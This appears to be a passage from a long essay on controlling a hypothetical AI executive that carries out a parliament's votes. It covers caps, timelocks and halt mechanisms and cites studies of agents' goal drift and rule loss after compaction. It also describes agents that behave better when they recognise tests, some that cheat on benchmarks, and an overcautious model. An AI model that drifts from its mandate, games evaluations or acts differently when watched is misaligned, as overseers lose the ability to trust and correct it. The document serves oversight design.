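US presidents have often changed policy without asking Congress, for instance when they bought Louisiana and desegregated the military. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) explains why such actions tend to last. A president can act quickly and without notice, and Congress must then respond to a policy that already exists. Reversing it takes a new law, and the president only needs to block the bill at one stage. Legislators also judge the policy mainly by what it does for their own constituents, so those who like the result have little reason to object to how it was made.

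In the region example, whether the parliament or the executive acts first can change the result by 30 percentage points, even with the same delegates and voting threshold. Suppose the whole region is undeveloped, changing the share left undeveloped takes 67 votes, and the executive prefers 20 percent. If the parliament acts first, a motion for 50 percent passes with 75 votes, because only the 25 delegates who want 80 percent would rather leave everything undeveloped. If the executive first develops all but 20 percent, the 60 delegates who want more protection are seven votes short of restoring any of the land.

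Legislatures seldom reverse such actions. Chu and Garvey (2014), in *Executive Orders*, cite a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. In 2005, for example, it repealed a 1912 order that had set up a naval oil reserve. According to Moe and Howell, Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of presidential vetoes.

A low rate of reversal doesn't show that presidents get whatever they want, because many orders are routine and presidents avoid actions that would provoke a reversal. Moe and Howell expect presidents to be bolder in foreign policy, where fewer constituents feel the effects. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner argue in *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* that major unilateral actions are scarce because Congress and the courts can turn the public against a president. But Jon Rogowski, whose research is covered in the same Niskanen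 Center podcast as their book, finds that presidents use many tools besides executive orders, especially under divided government, so counting orders misses much of what they do.

A software executive has no voters or reputation to worry about, so the parliament can't count on it to hold back in the same way. The 4 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often delegates would need to reverse their executive. But the executive could still act more easily than the delegates could reverse it, and its speed would widen that gap.

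### The arithmetic of speed

The number of irreversible departures before the delegates can respond is

actions per second × seconds until the first correction × share of actions that depart from the mandate × share of those that nobody can undo.

Suppose the executive takes 10 actions a second, and the delegates need an hour to notice a problem, debate it and vote. The executive will have taken 36,000 actions by the time they vote. If one in 1,000 departs from the mandate, that makes 36 departures. If a tenth of those are irreversible, the parliament accumulates 3.6 permanent departures an hour, or about 86 a day.

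The formula multiplies four quantities, so cutting any one of them to a tenth reduces the result to 0.36, but the four cuts have very different downsides.

| Quantity | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per second | From 10 to 1 | 32,400 fewer actions an hour |
| Time until the first correction | From 60 minutes to 6 | Hardly any debate |
| Share that depart from the mandate | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A much better executive, if one exists |
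| Share of departures that nobody can undo | From 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Irreversible actions wait for a check |

The last option, holding irreversible actions for a check, usually loses the least value. If a tenth of all actions are irreversible, the executive attempts 3,600 of them an hour. Suppose each has to wait an hour, during which a check catches nine departures in ten. If waiting reduces an action's value by 5 percent, the loss is equivalent to 180 actions an hour, compared with 32,400 if the executive slows down. Even if waiting made every held action worthless, the loss would be only a ninth of the loss from slowing everything down.

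This assumes that actions are equally valuable and that a component can identify the irreversible ones. If that component misses one irreversible action in 20, the number of permanent departures rises from 0.36 to 0.52. The executive shouldn't do the sorting, because it could describe felling a forest as temporary clearance.

Even when a departure is physically reversible, the delegates can reverse it only if they have the votes. The formula leaves this out and counts every such departure as harmless once they find it. Suppose half of the 32.4 physically reversible departures an hour produce results inside the gridlock interval. Those 16.2 will also stay, which brings the total without any special checks to 19.8 an hour.

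Mistakes also don't arrive evenly. An executive might follow its mandate perfectly for 999 hours, then misread one rule and get all 36,000 actions wrong in the next hour. Its average would still be one departure in 1,000 actions, but 3,600 irreversible departures would happen within that hour. A designer therefore needs to limit how much harm the executive can do in any one hour, as well as its average error rate.

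### Standing authority, caps and expiry dates

The delegates can't vote on 36,000 actions an hour, so they can instead grant the executive standing authority, which is permission to act on a class of matters without a fresh vote. The grants for the region might look like this.

| Class of action | What the executive may do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting fees | Act at once, under a permission that lapses after a year | A renewal vote |
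| Issuing temporary permits | Act at once, up to 50 a day | Applicants wait when demand is high |
| Making small boundary changes that the mandate allows | Announce the change, then act after an hour unless 51 delegates object | The old boundary stays for an hour |
| Felling old forest | Act only after a fresh vote | Some useful felling happens late or never |

Classes based on how much harm a mistake could do work better than classes based on subject. Sorting by subject would put a campsite permit and a mining permit in the same class, even though the delegates could cancel the campsite permit a week later but couldn't undo the digging of a mine.

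A cap limits the damage from a fault that nobody has foreseen. It has to apply to the total as well as the rate, because an executive that may clear one hectare an hour could clear 720 hectares in 30 days, or 1.4 percent of the region's usable land. The cap should also count related actions together, since otherwise the executive could split one large clearance into many small ones. Caps cause the most trouble in unusual weeks. After a flood, 300 households might need temporary permits on the same day, and with a cap of 50 a day, the last of them would wait until the sixth day. Letting 51 delegates raise the cap for a week would prevent this delay.

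Budgets cap what the executive can do and also change who has to win a vote. Moe and Howell call the power to grant money Congress's trump card, because a president who needs new funds has to get Congress to act, whereas one who only needs to protect an existing policy can block changes to it. For years, Congress used this power to refuse money for a legal unit that President Roosevelt had authorised by executive order in 1943. But presidents can start a programme with resources they already have and ask for more once it has gained supporters. An executive should therefore not be able to use its unspent allowance for one class of action on another.

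An expiry date has a similar effect. If ending a permanent permission takes 67 of 100 votes, any 34 delegates who like how the executive uses it can keep it in force. If the permission expires and renewing it takes 67 votes, any 34 who dislike it can end it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) adds that an agency with an expiring power has a reason to cooperate with Congress, and that expiry makes it less likely that new technology will turn an old power into something Congress never intended. Having many old permissions is also a problem, because laws start to conflict as they accumulate, and Moe and Howell point out that a president gains freedom by deciding how to reconcile them.

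Renewals take up the delegates' time. If there are 200 standing authorities and each renewal takes an hour, renewing them all every 30 days takes 28 percent of the parliament's time, while renewing them every 90 days takes 9 percent. To reduce the leverage of whoever writes the renewal motion, the parliament could still let the executive repair fences and finish a half-built bridge after an authority lapses.

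### A delay before execution

A required delay lets the delegates vote on a plan before the executive carries it out. In the US version, called report-and-wait, an agency tells Congress what it plans to do, then waits a set period, for example 45 days, before doing it. Congress can choose to count only the days when it is in session. A parliament could likewise count only the time when enough delegates are available, so that the executive gains nothing by announcing a plan when most of them are busy.

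When the delay ends, a disapproval rule lets the plan go ahead unless the delegates vote to stop it, while an approval rule blocks it unless they vote to pass it. Suppose the executive claims that its mandate allows a plan to cut the protected share from 50 percent to 30 percent, and 60 delegates oppose the plan while 40 support it. If each kind of vote requires 67 delegates, the plan goes ahead under the disapproval rule and fails under the approval rule. A disapproval rule that required only 51 would also stop it.

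In the United States, Congress usually needs two thirds of both chambers to block an executive action, because it has to pass a law that the president can veto. Congress once had an easier method. A 1932 law gave President Hoover wide power to reorganise the government but let either chamber alone reject a reorganisation plan. Hundreds of laws came to include such legislative vetoes, until the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 1983 because they changed people's legal rights without passing both chambers and going to the president. A parliamentary AI has no such rule unless its makers write one, so it could let a simple majority of delegates block a plan without giving the executive any say.

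The 1983 case also shows the risk of making a veto too easy. Immigration officials had let a former student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The House of Representatives overturned that decision, along with five others, without debate or a recorded vote. Delegates who block a plan should at least have to record their votes and say which part of the mandate the plan breaks.

Waiting is harmful when events move quickly. If a firebreak is cut an hour late, the fire may already have passed it. The Congressional Research Service describes several ways to reduce the harm. Congress can end the wait by voting to approve a plan early. It can also permit a temporary step, as when a president withholds money while Congress considers whether to cancel the spending. In disputes over government contracts, work generally stops only when a losing bidder complains, and officials can carry on if the matter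 is urgent enough.

These exceptions need limits too. The executive does little harm by closing a road for an hour while it awaits a vote, but if it keeps renewing the closure, businesses along the road may fail before the delegates decide. Temporary steps should end automatically. When the executive declares an emergency, it should have to name the harm that waiting would cause, and it should lose the power to declare another if the delegates find the claim was false.

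### When software carries out the vote

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on blockchains, already combine votes, delays and automatic execution. People who hold a DAO's tokens vote on proposals, and smart contracts can carry out the result. DAOs come closer than any government to having a fixed program as their executive.

A common arrangement uses two contracts. The first, called a governor, accepts proposals and counts the votes, usually weighted by how many tokens each person held when voting opened. The second, called a timelock, controls the organisation's funds. After a proposal passes, the governor queues it in the timelock, which carries it out only after a fixed wait. During the wait, anyone can read the code that is about to run. Members who object may be able to withdraw their money, and some organisations let a committee cancel the proposal.

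Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, shows what can happen when a waiting period comes before the deciding vote instead of after it. According to the security firm Halborn, Beanstalk's emergency procedure allowed a proposal to take effect 24 hours after submission if two thirds of the votes supported it. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds, waited 24 hours, and took out a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction. The loan came to more than a billion dollars, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. The attacker used it to buy enough votes to pass the proposal, which took effect immediately, and repaid it before the transaction ended. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

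The software did what its code specified. The 24-hour wait didn't help because it came before the decisive vote, when the proposal still appeared to have little support. A wait after the vote would have given members time to react, though they would still have needed a way to cancel the proposal or take out their money. Counting only tokens held when voting opened would have made the loan useless. Beanstalk had hired an auditor, but The Paypers reports that the developers introduced the flaw after the audit.

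Delegates in a parliamentary AI can't borrow seats on a financial market, but if the parliament keeps revising its seats as credences change, a brief swing in credences could pass a motion that would have failed an hour earlier or later. Freezing the seat allocation when a motion opens would prevent that. Beanstalk's loss is also a reason to examine emergency procedures as closely as ordinary ones, since an attacker will choose whichever is weaker.

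A timelock does not protect money that the executive can move without it. In 2023, token holders in Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, were voting on whether to give 750 million tokens to the network's supporting foundation. When 77 percent of the vote was against the proposal, the foundation disclosed that it had already begun selling tokens and called the vote a "ratification", according to The Block's *Arbitrum sells tokens amid 77% disapproval, claims DAO governance 'working as intended'* (2023). Nearly all of the 750 million had already moved to a separate treasury, the news site Blockworks reported, and the foundation had assigned 40 million to a loan and 10 million to conversion into cash.

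The foundation's defence had some merit. According to BeInCrypto, the foundation argued that somebody had to set up the voting system, including the thresholds for passing a proposal, before anyone could vote. A parliamentary AI will have the same problem on its first day. But setting up a voting system doesn't require selling tokens, so a founder's temporary powers could include the setup and exclude token sales.

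Token holders later rejected a proposal to make the foundation return 700 million tokens, with 84 percent against and under 15 percent in favour, according to ForkLog. The foundation seems to have gained an advantage by acting first, since most voters had opposed the transfer but most then declined to undo it. The two votes aren't strictly comparable, because different people may have taken part, and the proposal's sponsors themselves described the return as a symbolic gesture.

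Token holders did approve a cap. The Block reports that 700 million tokens went into a contract that releases them to the foundation over four years, an average of 14.6 million a month. A month of misuse would therefore put about 2 percent of the money at risk. The drawback is that the foundation cannot make one large investment early. A parliament could similarly keep the password to the land registry in the timelock and let the executive make only a limited number of changes each month.

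### Ordering a halt

The executive can still take some actions without a delay. If one of them goes wrong, the delegates need a way to stop the executive before they have agreed on what to do next.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop model output across the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At 10 actions a second, the executive could take up to 350 more actions in that time. At the earlier error rates, these would include an average of 0.035 irreversible departures, or about one for every 29 halts. If a fault had made every action a departure, 35 of them would be irreversible.

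The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the fault. If that takes five minutes, the executive takes another 3,000 actions first, for a total of 3,350, which is still less than a tenth of the 36,000 it would take if it kept running while the delegates debated. But if noticing takes 55 of the 60 minutes, a halt prevents only about 2,650 actions. Once the halt is fast enough, speeding up detection prevents more actions than speeding up the halt further.

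How a halt works matters as much as its speed. A parliament's halt order should cut off something the executive needs, such as its computing power or its access to the land registry, so that the halt doesn't depend on the executive's cooperation. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), Control Room marks a job as stopped, and the software that runs the model then refuses the job's next request for output, whether or not the model cooperates. The 35 seconds come from stored permissions that take time to update, and OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate. By contrast, Moe and Howell describe how US courts depend on the executive branch to enforce their rulings and so have a reason to avoid offending the president.

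Blocking a model's output wouldn't recall a contractor or stop a separate program that the model had already started. The region's executive would need to keep a list of everything it had started, stored where another component could read it and cancel each item.

Control Room also blocks output if it breaks down. This prevents a model from escaping control by disabling the system, but anyone who can crash the system can also stop the work. In research, a stoppage is mostly an inconvenience. But an executive that is pumping out floodwater or supervising a controlled burn could do more damage by stopping suddenly than by carrying on. Such tasks need a simple backup program that brings them to a safe end without the model.

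A small group of delegates, say ten, should be able to order a halt, because requiring 51 votes would bring back much of the delay that a halt is meant to avoid. Ten delegates who dislike a policy might then halt it repeatedly, blocking 36,000 actions each hour. To limit this, a halt could end after an hour unless 51 delegates extend it, and those who called it could lose the right to call another for a week if the delegates find that they had no good reason. The halt should also pause the countdown for every plan in the timelock, so that no plan takes effect while the delegates are still investigating the executive that proposed it.

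## Testing an executive before relying on it

Caps, delays and halts limit the damage an unfaithful executive can do, but a designer will also want to know how faithful the executive is before putting it in charge of the region. A faithful executive changes its actions when the vote changes, keeps them the same when only irrelevant wording changes, and returns to the parliament when its mandate runs out. No published experiment seems to have tested these properties in an agent that carries out other agents' votes. The available evidence comes from language-model agents doing simulated trading, programming, web and office tasks, which resemble parts of an executive's job.

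### Tests and their controls

An executive can pass a simple test for the wrong reason. Suppose it protects 50 percent of the usable land when nobody gives it a mandate. If the designer tests it only with a mandate for 50, it will get a perfect score even if it ignores mandates. The designer should find out what the executive does without a mandate, then try mandates for 20, 50 and 80 percent. If these produce 35, 50 and 65, the result moves only half as far as the mandate does, which means the executive is giving its own preference as much weight as the parliament's decision.

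To test the effect of wording, the designer can rewrite the mandate without changing its meaning, for instance by listing the delegates in a different order or calling the matter urgent. The designer should also repeat the original mandate several times, because results vary a little even when the wording stays the same. If those runs protect between 47 and 53 percent of the usable land, a result of 52 percent from a reworded mandate is within the normal variation. The designer should then make one change that does alter the meaning. A mandate for "half the total area, including all the rock and marsh" should reduce the protected share of the usable land from 50 percent to 30. If the executive still protects 50 percent, it may have passed the first test only because it ignores changes to the mandate.

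To test whether the executive returns to the parliament when it should, the designer needs pairs of similar cases, only one of which the mandate covers. Suppose the mandate fixes the boundary of the protected half and allows permits outside it. It covers an application for a campsite in the unprotected half, but not a flood that puts a fifth of the protected half under water. The executive should decide the application itself and refer the question of the flood to the parliament. If the test contained only cases like the flood, an executive that referred everything would get full marks. *AuthorizationBench*, the benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), measures whether agents stay within the authority that people grant them in ordinary language. It counts departures whether or not they do harm, and a test for an executive should do the same.

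### The closest existing test

Most research on voting agents, like the prototype by Ouwerx and colleagues, leaves out the executive. Ruan and Zhang describe one project in which language models propose, debate and vote on policies, but no second branch carries them out, and another that compares voting rules on fixed sets of questions. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents voted every ten turns on rules for their own later play. The rules included a 5 percent penalty for low contributions but relied on voluntary compliance. The study measured how well the group did, so its results don't show whether the agents followed the rules.

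*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses 600 situations drawn from accident reports and similar records, each written in four versions, one neutral and three that add urgency, authority or social pressure. Three specialist agents each recommend complying with a request, refusing it or referring it to a higher authority, and a final agent then decides. The final agent's departures from the majority show how an agent treats a divided vote, but they aren't disobedience, because it doesn't have to follow the majority.

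Final agents often gave one specialist more weight than the other two. Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to refer the request 69.8 percent of the time, but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2 percent of the time. A small Llama model did the opposite, following a lone recommendation to comply 80.5 percent of the time. When the specialists disagreed, all eight models chose the correct answer more often than the specialists' majority did, though for four of them the gain was under 5 points. A parliament has no answer key, and an executive that tries to improve on the vote is drifting from its delegates.

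A single agent gave the same answer to all four differently worded versions of a situation 83.9 percent of the time on average, and the group did so 72.6 percent of the time. Sheshanarayana and Magar ran each case once, so some of this inconsistency could be random variation. Of the cases that didn't require a referral, the single agent referred 3.8 percent and the group referred 28.3 percent, partly because all three specialists were looking for risks. At the group's rate, an executive taking 10 actions a second would send the parliament about 10,000 needless referrals an hour. The models were mostly small, and the strongest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a current model might do much better.

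*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead reports that a moderator that started with a strong preference could give way when most of the other agents argued against it, though there were only four runs per setting. Giving way to a majority is right if the majority has voted, but an executive that yields to whoever argues most after the vote could abandon its mandate without a new motion.

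A parliament can make irrelevant wording harmless by keeping it away from the executive. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, puts the part of an agent that people talk to and edit in a different system from the part that acts. In a check with five configurations, edits to the agent's persona left no trace in the checked fields of completed runs. A parliament could similarly send its executive the mandate without the debate. The executive would then have less context for interpreting an ambiguous mandate, which is another reason to have a separate court that reads the debate.

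### Holding a goal and changing it

An agent shows goal drift when it gradually moves away from the goal it started with. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated investment firm. In one version, the agent's goal was to minimise carbon emissions, and it then received emails and news articles that favoured profit. They compared its purchases with those of the same model in a baseline run without this pressure. If the model put 80 percent of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They used 20 random seeds for each test.

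All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Firmer instructions removed most of this drift, but it returned in three of the models when they had to pursue profit for a while before returning to cutting emissions. The agents were better at buying the right stocks afterwards than at selling the wrong ones. After a vote to raise protection from 50 to 80 percent, an executive could likewise refuse new permits but leave the old ones in force. A test should therefore measure the total protected area as well as the latest decisions.

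Part of this result does not hold for newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test over 30 trading periods with ten seeds. GPT-4o mini, one of the original four models, drifted again, but the newer models showed almost no drift.

The models did worse in other tests. In one, a newer model took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 periods. In another, Menon and colleagues edited the original instructions after 15 periods, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal without announcing the change. They also tried leaving the original goal in place and adding a later user message that contradicted it.

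| Model | Takes over a drifted record | Goal replaced without notice | Later message contradicts the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Return to the goal | Follow the new goal | Keep the original goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard version | Continues the drift | Follows the new goal | Usually follows the message |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal | Usually keeps the original goal |

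Replacing an executive's goal is similar to delegates changing their vote. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept the old goal, but the model usually switched when it reasoned at length before acting. A clear announcement of the change might have helped the models that failed to switch. The takeover results suggest that when a parliament replaces a drifting executive, the new one may copy the drift if it inherits the old record. The control is to give the same model a clean record. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from an inherited record, so the danger depends on the task.

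Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a model will pass another. Qwen3 did fairly well against contradictory messages but poorly in the other two tests. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones may have fewer of these failures, but a designer would still have to run every test on the model that will serve as the executive.

Tests also need to cover mandates on both sides of an issue, with pressure against each. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), which tested three models on three pairs of values, coding agents readily broke standing rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. An executive could likewise keep to a mandate to conserve 80 percent of the region under pressure to develop it, but abandon a mandate to conserve 20 percent under pressure to conserve more.

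### Rules that disappear from an agent's memory

An executive may also lose its mandate. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks periodically replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. They never did while the rule was in view, but after compaction they did in 30 percent of runs. Models given no rule took the same action in 47 percent of runs. This is an important control because it shows that models would have appeared to obey 53 percent of the time by default.

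The violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. In 81 compacted runs that other models rechecked, no agent broke a rule that the summary had kept, while 40 percent broke one that it had dropped. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation and by 6 points for general safety rules, which models tend to follow anyway. A mandate for 50 percent is more like an organisation's rule than a safety rule, since training gives a model little reason to prefer 50 to 45.

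A designer should test the executive together with whatever writes its summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Putting the full rule back after every compaction reduced violations to zero in Chen's main tests. This took about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A parliament could likewise put its mandates back in full after every compaction.

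Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found similar losses on programming tasks lasting hours. The agents had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. The models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. In 44 real programming sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build but 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. In the region's case, a summary would probably keep the instruction to build the road but might drop the one to stay out of the protected half.

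Compacting more often barely affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a designer who measures only whether the road gets built could miss that the executive has lost the rule. The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first summary, so they didn't show that forgetting the rules made agents cheat. Chen's experiment is better evidence of cause because it compares the same request with and without compaction.

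### Handing a plan to another agent

An executive may make a plan and leave another agent to carry it out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans, then gave each plan to a general-purpose agent running on the same model. On three of four benchmarks, the agent carried out all the steps in order in only 12 to 45 percent of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. In simulated household tasks, they followed 36 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

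An agent may sometimes have had a good reason to skip a step, and it is also hard to measure whether an agent followed its plan. When two people checked 100 of the household runs, their agreement had a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A parliament could avoid some of this difficulty by specifying results that software can check, such as the protected area on a map.

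Having software control the order of the steps helped considerably. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48 percent to 84 percent when a coordinator split the plan into smaller goals and assigned each one. Oota and colleagues' best result, 92 percent, came from carrying out several plans and keeping the most promising outcome. An executive can do that in a simulation, but not with real actions that can't be undone, such as felling a forest.

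Some failures are due to a lack of skill. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed 38.5 percent of human-written plans, and a third of their actions changed nothing on the web page. An executive that can't draw a map protecting 20 percent will fail the vote-change test however faithful it is. Before running that test, the designer should check that the executive can draw such a map when a single user asks.

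Users see similar failures in ordinary work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 13.0 percent of its user reports as violations of explicit instructions and 11.5 percent as departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't show how often agents depart from instructions.

To find where a failure begins, the designer can have the executive state each decision in a form that software can check before the executive acts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used this approach in simulated poker, with a reference answer for every decision. Faithfulness broke down more between an agent's reasoning and its stated decision than between that decision and the action. When Claude Haiku misapplied its own stated rule, it was too cautious 99.5 percent of the time. An executive with that tendency might refuse every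 doubtful permit and so protect well over 50 percent.

### A small experiment with a vote and an executive

None of these studies shows whether an agent is less faithful to a divided parliament than to a single user. A small experiment could test this. The researchers can write the debate and the vote themselves, since they are testing only the executive. The executive then uses mapping tools to divide the region. A run counts as a departure if the protected share of the usable land differs from the mandate by more than 5 percentage points.

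| Condition | What the executive receives | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Divided vote | The debate and a mandate that passed by 60 votes to 40 | 141 |
| Single user | The same mandate as an instruction from one person | 141 |
| No mandate | The debate, but no decision | 141 |

Each of the first two conditions would have 141 runs, split equally among mandates for 20, 50 and 80 percent. The runs without a mandate would show what the executive does by default. If the true departure rates are 5 percent for a single user and 15 percent for a divided vote, 141 runs per condition give about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would take about 435 runs per condition.

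If the two rates were close, designers could rely more on the large body of research about agents that serve one user. If departures were much more common after a divided vote, an obvious next step would be to hide the debate and the vote totals from the executive. The same set-up could later include a second vote halfway through, or a flood that the mandate doesn't cover.

### How many checks to run

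Rare departures take more checks to find. If 1 percent of actions depart from the mandate, one random check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and *n* independent checks all find nothing with probability 0.99ⁿ. For this to fall to 5 percent or less,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one departure.

An executive can pass the test and still depart from its mandate often. If it takes 36,000 actions an hour and departs in just under 1 percent of them, it makes almost 360 departures an hour. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier calculations, 299 checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding a departure, and a 95 percent chance requires 2,995 checks. If the checker fails to recognise one departure in five, it needs 373 checks to give the same assurance as the original 299.

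The checks must also be independent. Suppose the executive misreads the map of one valley in 100 and gets everything in that valley wrong. If the designer spreads 300 checks over only ten valleys, the chance of including a misread valley is about 10 percent. With 299 checks in 299 different valleys, the chance is 95 percent.

### Rare cases and recognisable tests

Random checks work poorly when departures from the mandate are concentrated in a few important cases. Suppose that in a typical hour only 36 of the executive's 36,000 actions have high stakes, such as felling old forest, and it departs from its mandate in 12 of those and nowhere else. It then departs in 1 of every 3,000 actions, so 299 random checks would probably include no high-stakes actions and would have a 9 percent chance of finding a departure. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take almost 9,000 checks.

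Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the actions into classes and checking each class separately. Eight random checks of high-stakes actions would give a 95 percent chance of finding a departure. Ruling out a departure rate of 1 percent in that class would still take 299 checks, or more than eight hours' worth of high-stakes actions.

The designer has to report each class's departure rate separately or weight the rates by class size. Checking 299 routine actions and all 36 high-stakes ones would turn up 12 departures, or 3.6 percent of the checks. The weighted rate for all actions is only 0.03 percent, but the delegates should worry about the high-stakes rate of one in three.

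Stratified sampling also depends on choosing the right classes. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Kurni (2026) compares concentrating checks on close votes with checking at random, at equal check rates, and points out that several agents can inherit the same wrong evidence, so a large majority may reflect a single mistake. Classes based on how much harm a mistake would do avoid that problem. Some checks should still be drawn at random from all actions, in case the designer has overlooked a class.

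These checks are less likely to find departures if the executive behaves differently when tested. Suppose it departs from its mandate in 1 percent of real actions, but recognises 90 percent of tests and always follows the mandate in those. It then departs in 0.1 percent of tests, so 299 checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding a departure. If it recognises every test, no number of checks will find one. Models may realistically recognise tests, since Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that models knew they were being tested.

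The designer can compare how the executive behaves in obviously artificial cases and in cases copied from real land records. If it behaves better in the artificial ones, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Similar behaviour in both would be less conclusive, because the executive might recognise both kinds as tests. The parliament will therefore also need to check the executive's actions once it starts work.

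## Checking the executive while it operates

An executive may recognise a test and behave better during it, so the parliament also has to check the executive's real work. Someone must choose what to examine, pay for the examination and judge the result. No study has tried this in a parliamentary AI. The evidence comes from mathematical models of government, the record of the US Congress, a benchmark in which software screened AI agents' commands, and a design for company computer systems that has no measurements yet.

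### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to watch the officials who carry out its laws. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect agencies on their own initiative, which uncovers violations and discourages new ones. In a "fire alarm", they wait for citizens, interest groups, whistleblowers or journalists to report a problem. In the region, a patrol might be a daily comparison of 100 randomly chosen permits with the map, and an alarm might be a resident's report of bulldozers in the protected half.

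Congress rarely inspects agencies itself. According to Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, McCubbins and Schwartz argued that this need not mean a loss of control, because the prospect of complaints alone deters some drift. Congress can also help the groups it favours by making it easier for them to approach an agency. Relying on complaints takes a legislature very little work until somebody makes one, while inspections take the same work whether or not anything is wrong.

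Either method works only if the legislature acts on what it learns. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects how US agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

Complaints are a weak check where outsiders see little. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) describes how Congress relies on outsiders to raise alarms about intelligence agencies, even though hardly anyone outside the agencies knows what they do. Journalists could expose poor conditions at the Walter Reed military hospital, but the public learned of the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping only through a leak. One senator complained that intelligence officials answer only if legislators know the right questions to ask. The committees that see the agencies' secrets also don't control their budgets;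 other committees do, often without seeing the secrets.

A parliament that learns about the region only by questioning its executive would have the same problem. Its delegates should be able to search the executive's records directly, and those who see the records should also have a say over the executive's resources.

### Who could complain, and from what records

| Possible complainant | What it could notice | Main weakness |
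|---|---|---|
| Delegates | A result that differs from their vote | They want the result closer to their own figure |
| Agents that the executive hires | Orders that conflict with the mandate | The executive chooses and instructs them |
| The land registry's software | A boundary change with no matching approval | It misses anything that bypasses the registry |
| Residents and permit applicants | Effects on the ground | They notice harm to themselves, not to the mandate |

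The European Union's AI Act has a comparable system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four outside sources of information under the Act: alerts from a scientific panel, reports from legally protected whistleblowers, complaints from citizens to national authorities, and complaints from companies that build on another company's general-purpose model. The Act doesn't give citizens a right to sue, so they depend on an authority to act on their complaints. A parliament could avoid that dependence by setting a deadline for answering complaints and sending unanswered ones to the court.

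All of these complainants need records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) collects the fields that guidance for companies requires: which agent acted, who authorised it, what data it used, what it did, whether the action passed a policy check, and a timestamp that nobody can alter unnoticed. The system should write each entry when the event happens, because an account written afterwards may be wrong. In a parliament, the authorisation field should record the mandate the executive relied on and how it interpreted that mandate. Otherwise a delegate could see that the executive licensed a road but not that it had classified the land as already developed.

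Even a log that nobody tampers with can be incomplete. In Jing's system, 9.7 percent of entries disappeared when two processes wrote to the log at the same time, and 31.3 percent when eight did. If eight agents worked for the executive and together departed from the mandate 36 times an hour, about 11 of those departures would be missing from the log. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The log reader also skipped damaged lines without warning, so a separate program had to count them.

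Long logs are also slow to search. Finding the oldest of 50,000 entries took 676 milliseconds at first and 228 milliseconds after Jing improved the search. An executive that logs 10 actions a second would write 50,000 entries in 83 minutes, so its log would need an index from the start.

### When to believe a complaint

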